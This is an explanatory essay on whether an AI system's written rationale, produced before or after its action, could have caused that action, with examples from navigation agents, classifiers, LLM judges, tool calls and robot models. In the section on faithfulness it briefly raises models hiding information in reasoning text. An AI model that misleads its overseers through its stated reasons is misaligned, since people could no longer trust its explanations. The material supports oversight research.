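# When an AI system states its reasons after it has acted: testing whether the reasons could have shaped the action

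## Actions, stated reasons and the order they are generated in

Many AI systems produce text giving reasons for their actions, such as labelling a document, calling a piece of software or moving a robot. People read this text to judge whether the system acted sensibly. Some systems write the reason before they act, and others write it afterwards. Text written after the action cannot have influenced the system's choice, however convincing it is.

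An indoor navigation agent in *Aux-Think* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides a simple example of the problem. At each step, the agent receives a written instruction, the current camera image and eight earlier frames. It then moves forward 25, 50 or 75 centimetres, turns 15, 30 or 45 degrees to either side, or stops. In the Post-Think variant, the agent outputs the move first and then writes an explanation. Suppose it outputs "turn left" and then writes that there is a door on the left and that the instruction was to go through the door. The explanation may be true, and the door may even be why the agent turned. But the agent chose "turn left" before it wrote anything about the door, so the written explanation did not cause the turn.

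The move is the action and the passage is its rationale. One can ask whether the rationale helped cause the action and whether it correctly describes the action's causes, but answering one question does not answer the other.

### Tokens, masks and the two orders

Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or symbols. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual way of producing them as a loop. A neural network takes the prompt and all the tokens produced so far, and computes a probability for every possible next token. A sampler draws one token according to those probabilities and appends it to the sequence. The loop repeats until the sampler draws a special end token. Models that work this way are called autoregressive, and *Continuous diffusion language models* (Dieleman, 2026)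 says that most modern language models are of this kind. The navigation agent has such a model at its core, with an image encoder attached, and its moves are ordinary tokens.

The network keeps a separate set of numbers for each token position and recomputes them at every layer. Attention lets one position use the numbers at other positions, and a table called the attention mask determines which ones. In an autoregressive model, each position can use only its own numbers and those at earlier positions. The same mask applies at every layer, so information from later positions cannot reach earlier ones indirectly either. For example, the numbers at position 12 in layer 5 come from positions 1 to 12 in layer 4, which come from positions 1 to 12 in layer 3, and so on down to the input. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) state that activity at a later position is never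 a causal parent of activity at an earlier one. *MicroLens* (2026), which presents a tool for inspecting a model's internal states, applies this to reasoning text by noting that if the model writes its reasoning after the question, the positions of the question cannot use it.

The order of generation can be written as a formula. Let x be the input, a the action and r the rationale. An action-first system generates its output as

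p(a, r | x) = p(a | x) · p(r | x, a)

and a reason-first system as

p(a, r | x) = p(r | x) · p(a | x, r).

In a design often called predict-then-explain, the action depends on the input alone, and the rationale depends on both the input and the action. In explain-then-predict, the rationale depends on the input alone, and the action depends on both the input and the rationale. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) gives formulas for both, and for a third design in which a single model generates the answer a and explanation r jointly from the input x, written p(r, a | x). The joint formula doesn't specify which comes first, so the order has to be checked in the system's actual token sequence.

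In a reason-first system, the formula allows the rationale to influence the action but doesn't guarantee that it does. *CRAFT* (2026), a paper on explainable models for 6G radio networks, says only that a reasoning trace generated before the label "can be" causally upstream of it. The model has the rationale among its inputs when it computes the action, but its weights may give that text little or no influence, for instance because the original input alone was enough to determine the action. Experiments are needed to find out whether the rationale has an effect. In an action-first system, the formula doesn't allow the rationale to influence the action.

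### Seeing a rationale and forcing one

Across the agent's outputs, the rationales closely match the actions. When the text mentions a door on the left, the agent nearly always turned left. This makes it tempting to object that the text must have something to do with the turn.

Some made-up numbers show what is wrong with the argument. Suppose that for a certain camera image an action-first agent turns left with probability 0.7 and right with probability 0.3. After a left turn it writes "door on the left" with probability 0.9, and after a right turn with probability 0.2. In 1,000 runs on the same image, one would expect these counts:

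| | "Door on the left" | Some other text | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turned left | 630 | 70 | 700 |
| Turned right | 60 | 240 | 300 |
| Total | 690 | 310 | 1,000 |

Someone who reads only the rationale and finds "door on the left" should conclude that the agent probably turned left, since it did so in 630 of the 690 runs with that text. Observing the rationale raises the probability of a left turn from 0.7 to about 0.91.

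Suppose an experimenter makes the rationale read "door on the left" in every run, whatever the agent would have written. The agent has already turned when the text appears, so it still turns left in 700 of 1,000 runs, and the probability stays at 0.7. Researchers on causation call this an intervention and mark it with the word "do". For an action-first system, p(a | x, do(r)) = p(a | x) for every r.

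A reason-first agent could produce exactly the same table. It would write "door on the left" with probability 0.69, then turn left with probability 0.91 if it had written that and 0.23 if it had written something else. But forcing this second agent to write "door on the left" would raise the probability of a left turn from 0.7 to 0.91, because for this agent p(a | x, do(r)) = p(a | x, r). Logs that record only which text went with which move can't distinguish the two agents, however many runs they cover, so telling them apart requires knowing the order of generation or intervening.

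Chatzi and colleagues treat replacing a token as an intervention of this kind, and give a rule for what the model would then have produced. The rule keeps every token before the replaced one, inserts the new token, and regenerates only what follows. In their example, a model answers that its favourite colour is blue, the colour of the sea. When "blue" is replaced with "purple", the regenerated text mentions lavender instead of the sea. The rule also reuses the random draws of the original run. This matters for any claim that a change in the text changed the action "with all else fixed", because a sampler with fresh random draws can give a different action on an identical input.

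Confusing the two can also introduce errors into the rationale itself. *Shaking the foundations* (2021) analyses models that learn to act by continuing recorded sequences, and finds that they fall into what it calls delusions when they treat their own actions as evidence about the world. An expert who turned left may have done so because of a door, so left turns in the recordings are a sign of doors. An agent that turned left because it sampled that action, which had a 70% probability, has no such reason. If it then writes its rationale by conditioning on "turn left", it may mention a door because doors and left turns went together in training. The risk is small when the observations settle the facts, as when the camera plainly shows whether there is a door, and larger when the expert knew something that the agent cannot see.

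### When the text cannot have mattered

A particular rationale cannot affect its own action if four conditions hold:

1. Each token depends only on the tokens before it. Where later tokens can feed back into earlier ones, the rationale and the action can shape each other while both are still forming.
2. Nothing revises or selects the action after the text exists. If a program generates several pairs of action and rationale and keeps the pair with the best text, the text helps to decide what the system does.
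3. The question concerns this action and not later ones. A rationale that stays in the model's context can influence the next move, even though it came too late for the last.
4. The weights and the prompt stay fixed. Training a model on rationales, or asking it for one, can change what it does before it has written any.

The mask therefore guarantees only the first of the four conditions. The other three depend on the program around the model and on the exact question.

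Most current language models meet the first condition, but diffusion language models do not. A diffusion model starts from a stretch of random or blank tokens and refines the whole stretch over repeated passes, using information from every position to update the others. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026), from Google DeepMind, describes a model of this type made by retraining the company's autoregressive model Gemma 4. The developers gave both models the sum 7 × (√(111 + 10) − 3) − 9² and asked for the answer first and the reasoning second. Gemma 4 wrote −1, worked through the steps, arrived at −25 and added a correction, but it could not change the −1 at the top. DiffusionGemma also leaned towards −1 in its early passes, but as the working took shape further down, the answer at the top changed to −15 and then to its final value of −25. This is one example, picked by the developers,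 so it shows that later reasoning can influence an earlier answer, but not how often this happens. DiffusionGemma also refines only 256 tokens at a time and freezes each block once it is done, so a rationale in a later block cannot change an action in an earlier one.

*Thinking Out of Order* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compared models on mathematics problems with the reasoning first and with the answer first. When asked for the answer first, the autoregressive model Qwen lost up to 67% of the accuracy it had with the reasoning first, while the diffusion model LLaDA lost at most 14%. Dream, a diffusion model derived from an autoregressive one, lost 46% on one of the benchmarks. So the diffusion architecture makes later text available to the answer, and training seems to affect how much the model uses it.

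Yu and colleagues also looked at when the answer became final. LLaDA normally settles the tokens it is most confident about first, wherever they are in the text. On their hardest problems, the answer at the top became final at about step 203 of 256. When the researchers made LLaDA settle its tokens from left to right, the answer became final at about step 13. The position of an action in a diffusion model's output therefore doesn't reliably show when the model chose it, and readers also need to know how the sampler works.

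The Gemma 4 output also shows that whether the reasoning came before the action can depend on which line a program reads. A program that reads the first line acts on −1, and the reasoning had no part in that. If it reads the last line of the same output instead, it acts on −25, and the reasoning came before the action.

The navigation agent seems to meet all four conditions when it runs as Wang and colleagues describe. It generates tokens in order, and nothing revises the move. In its training formula, each move depends on the instruction, the current image and the earlier images, but not on past rationales, so an explanation written at one step is not available at the next step either. Other designs do feed the text back, such as *TacitVLA* (2026), a robot-control model that uses the text from earlier steps as memory on long tasks.

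### One rationale and the practice of writing them

Producing rationales can still affect how an action-first system behaves, because the practice can influence the weights and the prompt, which are both in place before the action. The particular rationale about the door, however, has no effect on the action it explains.

Wang and colleagues found that their agent navigated worse when it wrote explanations than when it only output moves, whether the explanation came before or after the move. When it comes after, they suggest, "the need to produce follow-up explanations still alters the model's hidden states" and takes capacity away from the decision. This cannot happen within a single run, because the hidden states that produce the move do not depend on words that come later. It is quite plausible as an effect of training, though, since the same weights have to produce both the move and the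 explanation, and learning one can interfere with the other.

Training on reasoning text can also improve a system's actions. In *TacitVLA*, it raised the success rate by up to 17.1% over the same architecture trained without it, even though the part that computes movements, the action expert, never reads the reasoning text of the current call. A prompt that asks for reasons can affect the answer too. *Post-Reasoning* (2026) uses a prompt to instruct a model to state its answer immediately and then justify it, and the model can read that instruction before it answers.

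"Did the explanation matter?" can mean whether the agent would still have turned left if this passage had said something different, or whether it would have done so if nobody had ever trained or asked it to write such passages. Comparing a model that explains itself with one that does not can answer only the second question.

The case is harder when a model prepares its explanation in advance. While computing the action, it might already be working out material for the later text, and that material might affect the action. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) separates two ways a model's internal state could carry information about later tokens. The model may compute something that is useless now but will be useful later (pre-caching), or the features that are useful now may also happen to be useful later (breadcrumbs). The paper found little pre-caching in small models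 such as GPT-2 and more in larger ones. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) tested the idea on Gemma 2, and its results favored breadcrumbs. The features that looked most like pre-caching contributed less to predicting future tokens than ordinary features did. The test covered at most five tokens ahead, and a rationale can run to a hundred, so it does not rule out longer preparation.

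We don't need to settle whether models anticipate their explanations to answer the question about causes. If a model does anticipate its explanation, it computes that anticipation from the input before it acts, so the anticipation may well be a cause of the action. The same process produces the written explanation after the action, so replacing that text would leave the action unchanged.

### Two kinds of faithfulness

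Researchers call an explanation faithful when it gives the real reasons for what a model did, but they have used the word for two different things. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024) distinguished them. An explanation has explanatory faithfulness if it reflects the model's decision-making process. Causal faithfulness also requires that the model's prediction causally depends on the reasoning it generated. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) instead treats causal dependence as a separate question, which is more useful because a rationale can meet either criterion without meeting the other.

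If the agent turned because of the door, its sentence about the door is accurate, even though the sentence had no effect on the turn. In a system that states its reasons first, the reasons could affect the answer and still mislead a reader. Siegel and colleagues point out that a model might come to use words in ways that people do not, either by drift or because training pushed it to hide information in the text. A person who read the reasoning in the ordinary sense would then misunderstand why the model answered as it did.

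For an explanation to be causally faithful, the model must at least generate it before the prediction. A rationale generated after the action can therefore have only explanatory faithfulness. "Before" refers to the order of computation rather than the position in the text, because in a diffusion model such as DiffusionGemma, the reasoning can appear below the answer and still have helped to produce it.

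An action-first rationale is not automatically a faithful explanation of the action. Researchers test for faithfulness separately, for example by changing the input and checking whether the explanation mentions the change that altered the action. There is some reason to doubt that the navigation agent's rationales are faithful. Wang and colleagues had a larger model, Qwen-2.5-VL-72B, write the reasoning for each of more than 320,000 training examples, all of which came with the correct move. The agent learned to reproduce what another model would write about an expert's move, and nothing in the training compared that text with the agent's own reasons for turning.

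## Finding the decision in classifiers, chat answers and tool calls

Classifiers, chatbots and tool-calling agents often produce the action and the rationale in one stream of text. If the model is autoregressive, that text shows which parts of the rationale came too late to influence the action. There are three steps:

1. Get the raw output in the order in which the model generated it, including anything the program normally hides.
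2. Find the action that the program carries out, and mark the first token that settles it.
3. List everything the model wrote before that token.

A token settles the action if every continuation that the format allows leads to the same action. For a classifier that must answer "entailment" or "neutral", the first token of either word settles it. Anything before that token could have influenced the action. The choice remains open until then, though the model may have been nearly certain well before.

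### Three designs for classifiers

In 2018, before chatbots became common, Camburu and colleagues trained classifiers on labels paired with written explanations. They tried both orders, predicting first and explaining first, according to *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?* (Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues, 2023).

Jang and Lukasiewicz (2021), in *Are Training Resources Insufficient?*, built predict-then-explain, explain-then-predict and joint classifiers from the same language model, T5. One task was to decide whether a second sentence follows from a first. In their example, the first sentence describes a land rover being driven across a river, and the second describes a vehicle crossing a river. In the predict-then-explain design, one model receives the two sentences and outputs the label "entailment". A second model receives the sentences and that label, and writes an explanation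 such as "A land rover is a vehicle". In the explain-then-predict design, the explanation comes first and the labelling model receives it as input.

The order of label and explanation is easy to establish here because each model's input shows what information it had. The labelling model in the predict-then-explain design did not use the explanations even in training, so its test accuracy was 90.81% whether the researchers had explanations for 10%, 30% or all of the training examples. The accuracy of the explain-then-predict design fell from 89.22% with all the explanations to 83.87% with 10% of them.

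Jang and Lukasiewicz describe joint models as generating the label and the explanation "simultaneously", but T5 writes one token at a time, so one must come before the other. Neither the word "joint" nor Sun's joint formula specifies the order; only the output format does. A model is action-first if it is trained to write "entailment, because a land rover is a vehicle" and reason-first if it is trained to write "a land rover is a vehicle, so entailment".

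A close match between label and explanation is poor evidence that the explanation came first, because a model that already has a label can write an explanation to fit it. Jang and Lukasiewicz trained other models to guess the correct label from the explanation alone. On one set of commonsense questions, these models were right 58% of the time with explanations written after the label and 36% of the time with explanations written before it.

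A prompt can set whether a chatbot gives its decision before or after its reasons. Huang and colleagues had ChatGPT classify film reviews and score the importance of every word. When they asked for the prediction first, one output began with "(1, 0.8)", meaning positive with a confidence of 0.8, followed by the word scores. The "1" settles the label, and only an opening bracket comes before it. When they asked for the explanation first, all the word scores came before the "1".

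### Models that grade text

Developers often use one language model, known as an LLM judge, to grade the output of others. Some judges explain their verdict before giving it, and others explain it afterward. The prompt in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) asks for an explanation first and then the verdict, a letter in double square brackets. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) includes an "evidence-first" instruction, but it tells the judge to check the evidence internally, and the output is a single token, A or B, so no written evidence comes before the verdict.

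*On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) adapted a grading prompt that had asked for an explanation and then a score, deliberately putting the score first. The grades then agreed better with human ratings, and each needed 10 tokens instead of about 150. Ten tokens leave hardly any room for an explanation, so this judge gives little more than a score.

The program that reads the verdict can also change the order. Many programs compare the probabilities of the two allowed letters as the judge's first token and take the more likely letter, rather than letting the judge write freely. *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) examines what happens when the judge would have started with something else, such as working through the problem. On a benchmark of technical questions, three Qwen3 models would have done so for 12% to 49% of the response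 pairs they compared, although the prompt asked for exactly one character.

Villuri and colleagues showed each pair in both orders. A judge that goes by content should prefer the same response both times. On 924 pairs where the judge would not have opened with a verdict, the forced reading switched to the other response 89.7% of the time, almost always because it picked whichever response came first. When the same models could write out their reasoning before the verdict was read, they switched 47.5% of the time. The program running the model can therefore determine whether the verdict comes before or after the reasons, even with the same model and prompt.

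A judge that opens with one verdict sometimes concludes with another. Qwen3-4B did so in 15 of 271 cases, and Llama-3.1-8B in none of 300. In those 15 cases, as with Gemma 4's two answers to the same sum, the action depends on which one the program reads. Small format changes can also affect how often a judge opens with a verdict. Replacing the verdict letters X and Y with 1 and 2 raised Qwen3-8B's rate from 51% to 68% of pairs, so the marking has to use the exact prompt that the system runs on.

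Finding the verdict is harder when the reasoning comes first, because the reasoning usually mentions several of the possible answers. Villuri and colleagues searched for phrases such as "the answer is X" and ignored letters mentioned on their own. *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions* (2026) compared answer-first and reason-first outputs from models that answer questions about images, and found the reason-first outputs noisier and harder to parse until fine-tuning made the format consistent.

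A model prompted to reason carefully may still state its conclusion before its reasons. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), a prompt that led the model through structured reasoning stopped helping when the output format put the conclusion first.

### A tool call, token by token

A tool call is text that a program turns into an operation, such as sending an email or issuing a refund. Models often write it in JSON, a format made up of named fields and their values. Suppose a customer of an online shop reports that a mug arrived broken, and the shop's agent can call either `issue_refund` or `send_replacement`. The agent writes:

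`{"name": "issue_refund", "reason": "The mug arrived broken.", "arguments": {"order": 4471, "amount": 18}}`

The choices become final at different points in this line:

| Newly written text | What it settles |
|---|---|
| `{"name": "` | That there will be a tool call |
| `issue` | The tool, since the other name starts with "send" |
| `_refund", "reason": "The mug arrived broken.",` | Nothing further |
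| `"arguments": {"order": 4471,` | The order number |
| `"amount": 18}` | The amount, once the bracket closes, since 18 could still have become 180 |

Moving the "reason" field changes what the reason can influence. Let x be the conversation so far, n the tool's name, v the argument values and r the reason. With the reason first, the model generates

p(r | x) · p(n | x, r) · p(v | x, r, n)

and the reason can affect both the tool and the values. With the reason between the name and the arguments, as in the example, it generates

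p(n | x) · p(r | x, n) · p(v | x, n, r)

and the reason can affect the values but not the choice of tool. With the reason last, it generates

p(n | x) · p(v | x, n) · p(r | x, n, v)

and the reason can affect neither.

The middle position is the easiest to misread. The agent had already chosen to send a refund when it wrote "The mug arrived broken", even though the sentence sounds like a reason for that choice. If an experimenter replaced it with "Only the handle is chipped, so half the price is fair", the amount might drop to 9, but the tool would still be `issue_refund`. Likewise, a "reason" field between the "order" and "amount" arguments can influence the amount but not the order number.

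If the model has already committed itself to calling a tool instead of replying to the customer, even a reason at the start of the JSON comes after that decision. *R2IF* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this with a format that puts a block of reasons before a separate block for the tool call. In training, a correct call earns its basic reward only if the reasons come first. The decision to call no tool also comes after the reasons. Cheng and colleagues note that reasoning in this position can still be a rationalisation that does little to guide the call.

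### How software sets the order of the fields

Developers usually describe the fields they want in a schema, and the provider's software blocks any token that would break it. Providers have handled the order of the fields in different ways, even though the schema seems to fix it.

According to OpenAI's documentation, as users quote it in the forum thread *Structured output JSON reorder in playground*, the output follows the order of the keys in the schema. The worked example in OpenAI's *structured outputs* guide puts the reasoning first, listing the steps of an equation before a field named "final_answer". The forum thread began when a user got "answer" before "reason" after a web interface had rearranged the schema.

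Google's Gemini used to sort fields alphabetically by default, according to documentation quoted in another forum thread, *Does Gemini OpenAI-Compatible Mode Structured Outputs Preserve Key Ordering?* Alphabetical order puts "action", "answer" and "decision" before "reason". In *Output order in structured outputs*, a developer wanted Gemini to fill in "reasoning" before "primary_categories", but "primary_categories" arrived first. Renaming "reasoning" to "explanation" moved it to the front. Castillo, in *The good, the bad, and the ugly of Gemini's structured outputs*, also found that Gemini did not keep the schema's order in function calling. Google's *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API* (2025) announced that the API now keeps that order for Gemini 2.5 and later models.

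According to Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, the company's software keeps fields in the schema's order, except that it puts required fields before optional ones. If a developer lists an optional "reason" first and a required "action" second, the model writes the action first. If both fields are marked as required, the model writes the reason first.

A rationale can also be split between several fields, and each needs its own place in the list. *Can Group Relative Policy Optimization Improve Thai Legal Reasoning and Question Answering?* (2025) trained a model to write its reasoning, then its answer, then the legal citations, so the reasoning could shape the answer but the citations could not. When the researchers retrained the model to write the citations before the answer, nearly all of its scores fell. They suggest that writing the answer first may help the model gather the information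 it needs before listing its sources. The lower scores may well mean that the citations did influence the answers, but made them worse.

Logs may not show the order in which the model wrote its output, because programs often convert JSON into an internal object and display the fields in a different order. The raw text and the output streamed as the model writes are safer evidence.

### Where the "think" field falls in Think-Augmented Function Calling

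A real design with an added reasoning field comes from Wei, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think-Augmented Function Calling*. They add an argument named "think" to each tool, and the model fills it with its reasoning. Software strips it out before the tool runs, so it has no direct effect on what the tool does. Writing P for the ordinary arguments and C for the context, which includes the tool descriptions and the conversation, they give the order of generation as

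p(P, think | x, C) = p(think | x, C) · p(P | x, C, think).

This formula covers the arguments but not the choice of tool. In the usual format, a call's name comes before its arguments. For instance, the sample stream in Anthropic's *Thinking* guide shows a call opening with the name `edit_file` and an empty input. Since "think" is an argument, it falls in the middle position, after the tool's name. Wei and colleagues write that it guides "function selection" as well as the argument values, but it comes too late to guide the choice of the tool whose call contains it.

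Other text could have guided that choice. Wei and colleagues ran their agents inside ReAct, a framework in which the model alternates between written reasoning and actions, so the model had already written some reasoning before each call. Someone who studied only the "think" field would miss that reasoning.

The formula also assumes that "think" comes before the other arguments, but the order depends on the software. Wei and colleagues register the field as optional. Under Anthropic's current rule for structured outputs, an optional "think" field would come after all the required arguments, so it could not influence them.

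The design adds a separate piece of reasoning directly before the value of each argument that scores above a complexity threshold. A database query might have one for the choice of table and another for the filter. The reasoning about the filter comes after the table, so it can affect the filter but not the table.

The added reasoning seems to help a little. Across seven models, the average share of tasks completed rose by 1.7 to 2.5 percentage points. GPT-4o, acting as a judge, preferred the new argument values in about 70% of comparisons and the standard ones in about 18%. These results fit the idea that the "think" field improves the values, but they don't isolate the effect of the words written in it, because the researchers also refined the field's description over five rounds and the model can read that description before it writes anything.

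### Reasoning that comes before the visible answer

Many current models reason in text that users never see. According to Anthropic, Claude models write "thinking" blocks before their visible response and sometimes between tool calls. On recent models, these blocks come back empty by default. A developer can ask for their content but receives only a summary written by a different model. Anthropic also encrypts the blocks, so a saved transcript doesn't reveal the reasoning either.

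Suppose a model of this kind assesses a loan application and replies, "Approve. The applicant's income covers the payments." The visible text is action-first. With h for the hidden reasoning, the full order is

p(h | x) · p(a | x, h) · p(r | x, h, a).

The sentence about income had no influence on the approval, but the hidden reasoning may have had a great deal, and may even have included the same point about income. It would be wrong to conclude from the visible reply that the model decided without reasoning, or from the hidden reasoning that the visible sentence played a part.

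Putting a visible "reason" field before the action doesn't solve this problem, because the model may have already decided in the hidden text. Anthropic also warns that a field asking for step-by-step reasoning may lead the model to refuse, and recommends asking for a short explanation instead. A visible reason from these models is therefore likely to be a brief account, with the working in the hidden text.

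Hidden reasoning usually leaves signs. An empty thinking block still shows that the model reasoned, and customers pay for the hidden tokens, so the bill can list more tokens than the visible text contains. Some models let developers switch reasoning off, as Villuri and colleagues did with Qwen3. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 do not, although they may skip reasoning on simple requests. Some other Claude models let developers force a tool call, in which case the response starts with the call and has no thinking block.

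### Choices that earlier words already imply

The deciding token can come earlier than the field names suggest. Google's 2025 announcement gives an example of a model checking messages for spam. If the message is spam, the output has a field named "reason" followed by the type of spam. If it isn't, the output has a field named "summary" followed by a safety rating. Because only the spam output has a "reason" field, the model has already chosen spam when it writes that field's name. The explanation that follows can influence whether the model then labels the message as phishing or a scam, but not whether it classifies the message as spam.

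Ordinary wording can similarly make an action predictable without strictly settling it. In Huang and colleagues' explanation-first example, ChatGPT scored eight words and a full stop on a scale from −1 to 1. Four scores were positive and the rest were zero, which left little doubt about the label before the "1" appeared. The scores came before the label and could have influenced it, but the model may have settled on "positive" before writing any of them. Researchers can sometimes read a coming choice, such as which tool a model will call, from the model's internal states before the text names it.

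An earlier model call may have narrowed the choice too. *Attentive Reasoning Queries* (Karov, Zohar and Marcovitz, 2025) describes Parlant, a framework for customer-service agents in which the model answers a set of questions in JSON before it gives its response. Within that call, the reasons come before the response. But an earlier call scores each of the company's guidelines from 1 to 10 for relevance, and only those that score 6 or more become active. The agent can use a tool only if a guideline attached to it is active. If the refund guideline scores 5, the later call has no refund tool available, so its written reasons for sending a replacement played no part in ruling out a refund.

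## Finding the decision in navigation agents, robots and vehicles

A tool call is text, so its place in the output shows which reasons came too late to influence it. A robot's movement may not appear in the text. Motors need numbers, such as target joint angles, many times a second, and in many robots a separate component computes them. The transcript shows the order in which the model wrote its words, but not when that component computed the movement or whether it had access to the words.

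Many of these robots run on vision-language-action models, or VLAs, which take images and an instruction and output commands. The main model in a VLA is a language model that can also process images. In some VLAs, it writes the commands itself, as tokens. Others add an action expert, a smaller network that computes the movement from the main model's internal states. *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (Jiang, Clemons and colleagues, 2026) explains that this kind of expert reads the numbers the main model has stored for the positions in its sequence. A written sentence can therefore influence the movement only if the expert can access the numbers stored for that sentence, or other numbers that depend on them.

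### Tracing the movement back from the motors

An evaluator can find the decision by tracing the command that the motors follow back to the component that produced it. This is easy for the indoor navigation agent in Aux-Think, because the main model writes each move as a token and a program carries it out. *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes a household robot in which the action expert produces the command. Fifty times a second, it sets target positions for the arms, grippers and torso and a target speed for the wheeled base, and simple controllers drive the motors towards those targets. In a self-driving car, the command may be the steering and braking, or a planned path that a controller follows.

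The next step is to list everything this component can read, which may include camera images, joint positions, the instruction, text the model has just written and text a program has kept from earlier. The list also has to cover indirect routes. Choghari, Kooijmans and colleagues (2026), in *FineART*, extended π0.5 into an open model called FineART-VLA. When FineART-VLA computes a movement, the images and text form one block in which every position can read every other. If an experimenter hid only the text positions from the action expert, information from the text could still reach it through the image positions.

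The last check is timing. An action expert usually computes a short run of future commands at once, called an action chunk. In π0.5, a chunk has 50 commands, or one second of movement. If the model finishes a new sentence 0.4 seconds into a chunk, that sentence did not influence the commands still waiting in the chunk. It can affect the next chunk, or the rest of this one if the program discards the waiting commands and computes new ones. FineART-VLA's software can do this when a person changes the instruction.

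Many action experts compute a chunk by flow matching. They start with random numbers and adjust the whole chunk over several passes (ten in π0.5). The text doesn't change during these passes, so every command in the chunk can depend on every word that the expert can read.

There are five common arrangements:

| Arrangement | What the component that computes the movement reads | Can a rationale be upstream of the current movement? |
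|---|---|---|
| One stream, reason-first | Images, instruction and the text just written | Yes |
| One stream, action-first | Images and instruction | No |
| Action expert that reads the text | Images, joint positions and the text | Yes |
| Separate outputs for action and language | An internal state that the language output also reads | No |
| Slower or reused text | New images and older text | Only the older text |

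"Yes" means only that a route exists, and some driving models largely ignore the reasoning they write.

### One stream of text

In embodied chain-of-thought, or ECoT, a robot model writes its reasoning and its action in a single stream. According to *Fast ECoT* (Duan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), at every step the model restates the task, makes a plan, picks a subtask, names a rough movement and notes the objects it sees. Then it writes about seven tokens that encode the action. All the reasoning comes before those tokens, so any of it can influence them.

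The Post-Think navigation agent uses the opposite order, choosing an action before it writes its explanation, so the explanation comes too late to shape that action. For both designs, marking the token that settles the action works the same way as it does for a tool call.

### An action expert that reads the text

Suppose someone tells a π0.5 robot to "put away the dishes". The main model writes a subtask, such as "pick up the plate", and the action expert then computes the arm's movement. Let o be the camera images and joint positions, ℓ the instruction, s the subtask and a the movement. Black and colleagues write the process as

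p(s, a | o, ℓ) = p(s | o, ℓ) · p(a | o, s).

The instruction ℓ does not appear in the last term, so in this formula it can affect the movement only through the subtask. This puts the subtask about as far upstream of the movement as a text can be.

"Pick up the plate" describes what the robot is about to do more than why, but it still serves as a rationale when an observer takes it as the reason the arm reached left.

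One test by Choghari and colleagues suggests that the subtask has a large effect. They had a version of FineART-VLA prepare breakfast, which takes several minutes. The model succeeded in none of 25 attempts when it wrote its own subtasks, but in 19 of 25 when a person supplied them. The person also decided when each subtask was complete, so some of the improvement may have come from better timing rather than better wording.

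The same trained model can run in different arrangements. In FineART-VLA, the main model can write the subtasks, a person can supply them, or the program can pass the original instruction straight to the action expert, in which case the model writes no text. Published code can also differ from the paper. According to Hugging Face's *π₀.₅ (Pi05) (LeRobot)*, the version of π0.5 in its robotics library supports only the flow-matching part and leaves out subtask prediction. A robot running that version writes no subtasks, so the formula above does not explain its movements.

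### Words and movement from the same internal state

*StellaVLA* (2026), from the StellarEdge AI technical team, presents a model with two outputs that work side by side. The main model turns its input into an internal state. A small network computes the action chunk from that state, and a language output uses the same state to write the current subtask and a description of the movement. Neither output reads the other. With h for the internal state and r for the text, the model computes

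p(a | h) · p(r | h).

Changing the stated reason, r, does not change the action, whether the robot finishes the reason or the action first. The developers remove the language output when the robot is in use, and the action network still works without it.

The text could still match the movement very closely. During training, software turned each recorded movement into words, such as a shift of five centimetres forward and a closing gripper, and the model learned to produce both. We would expect this training to make the text accurate even if the words don't steer the arm, so accuracy is not evidence that they do. The text also describes only what the arm does, not what made the model choose that movement.

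A car could use the same layout, with one output for the planned path and another for the message on the passenger's screen. If the message is "slowing for a pedestrian", the pedestrian may well be why the car slowed, but the car would have braked the same way if the message had been "slowing for a red light".

Some other text does influence the movement in *StellaVLA*. At the start of a task, the program retrieves a recorded demonstration of a similar task and puts it in the prompt with a written plan and subgoals. The main model reads this text before it produces the internal state, so the text can affect every later movement. But the text describes another robot's or person's run, and the model didn't write it as a reason for its current action.

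Other designs also keep the current text from the component that computes the movement, as TacitVLA does with its action expert.

### Text from an earlier moment

Duan and colleagues made ECoT faster by storing the latest reasoning text and reusing it. At each step, their program sends the model several requests at once, one for each part of the reasoning and one for the action. The action request includes the new camera image and the stored text. In the asynchronous version, the robot moves as soon as the action is ready, while the other requests continue in the background and update the stored text for later steps.

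This makes logs easy to misread. Suppose the stored text is "the plate is on the left", and then someone slides the plate to the right. At the next step, the action request reads a new image showing the plate on the right, along with the old sentence. Meanwhile, another request writes "the plate is on the right". A log grouped by step will show the new sentence next to a movement that only the old one could have influenced. To find the text that could have influenced the movement, one needs to know what was in the store when the action request read it.

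In recorded robot episodes with ECoT reasoning, an average of 91.6% of the plan's text stayed the same from one step to the next. Details such as object positions change more. On simulated tasks that vary the layout of objects, the asynchronous version succeeded 75% of the time, compared with 83% for the version that waits for all its requests to finish. Duan and colleagues suggest that the larger time gap between reasoning and action may be the cause.

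A robot's action expert, which computes its movements, can read text that is updated less often than the movements are. π0.5 writes subtasks this way, and FineART-VLA keeps one subtask for several action chunks. FineART-VLA's software requests a new subtask at set intervals and doesn't detect when the robot has completed the old one, so "Pick up the plate" may still be the active text when the plate is already in the gripper. The action expert then still reads the subtask, even though it poorly describes what the robot now needs to do.

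### The action that appears twice

π0.5 contains a trap for anyone who reads its text stream, because it learned to produce the same movement in two forms. One is a series of tokens in the text stream, in a compressed code called FAST. The other is the set of numbers that the action expert computes. Black and colleagues first trained the main model for 280,000 steps with tokens alone, which is an efficient way to train, and then added the expert and trained both forms for another 80,000 steps. When the robot runs, the main model writes the subtask and the expert computes the movement. Driess, Springenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models*, develop this approach further and state that their model needs the action tokens only for training.

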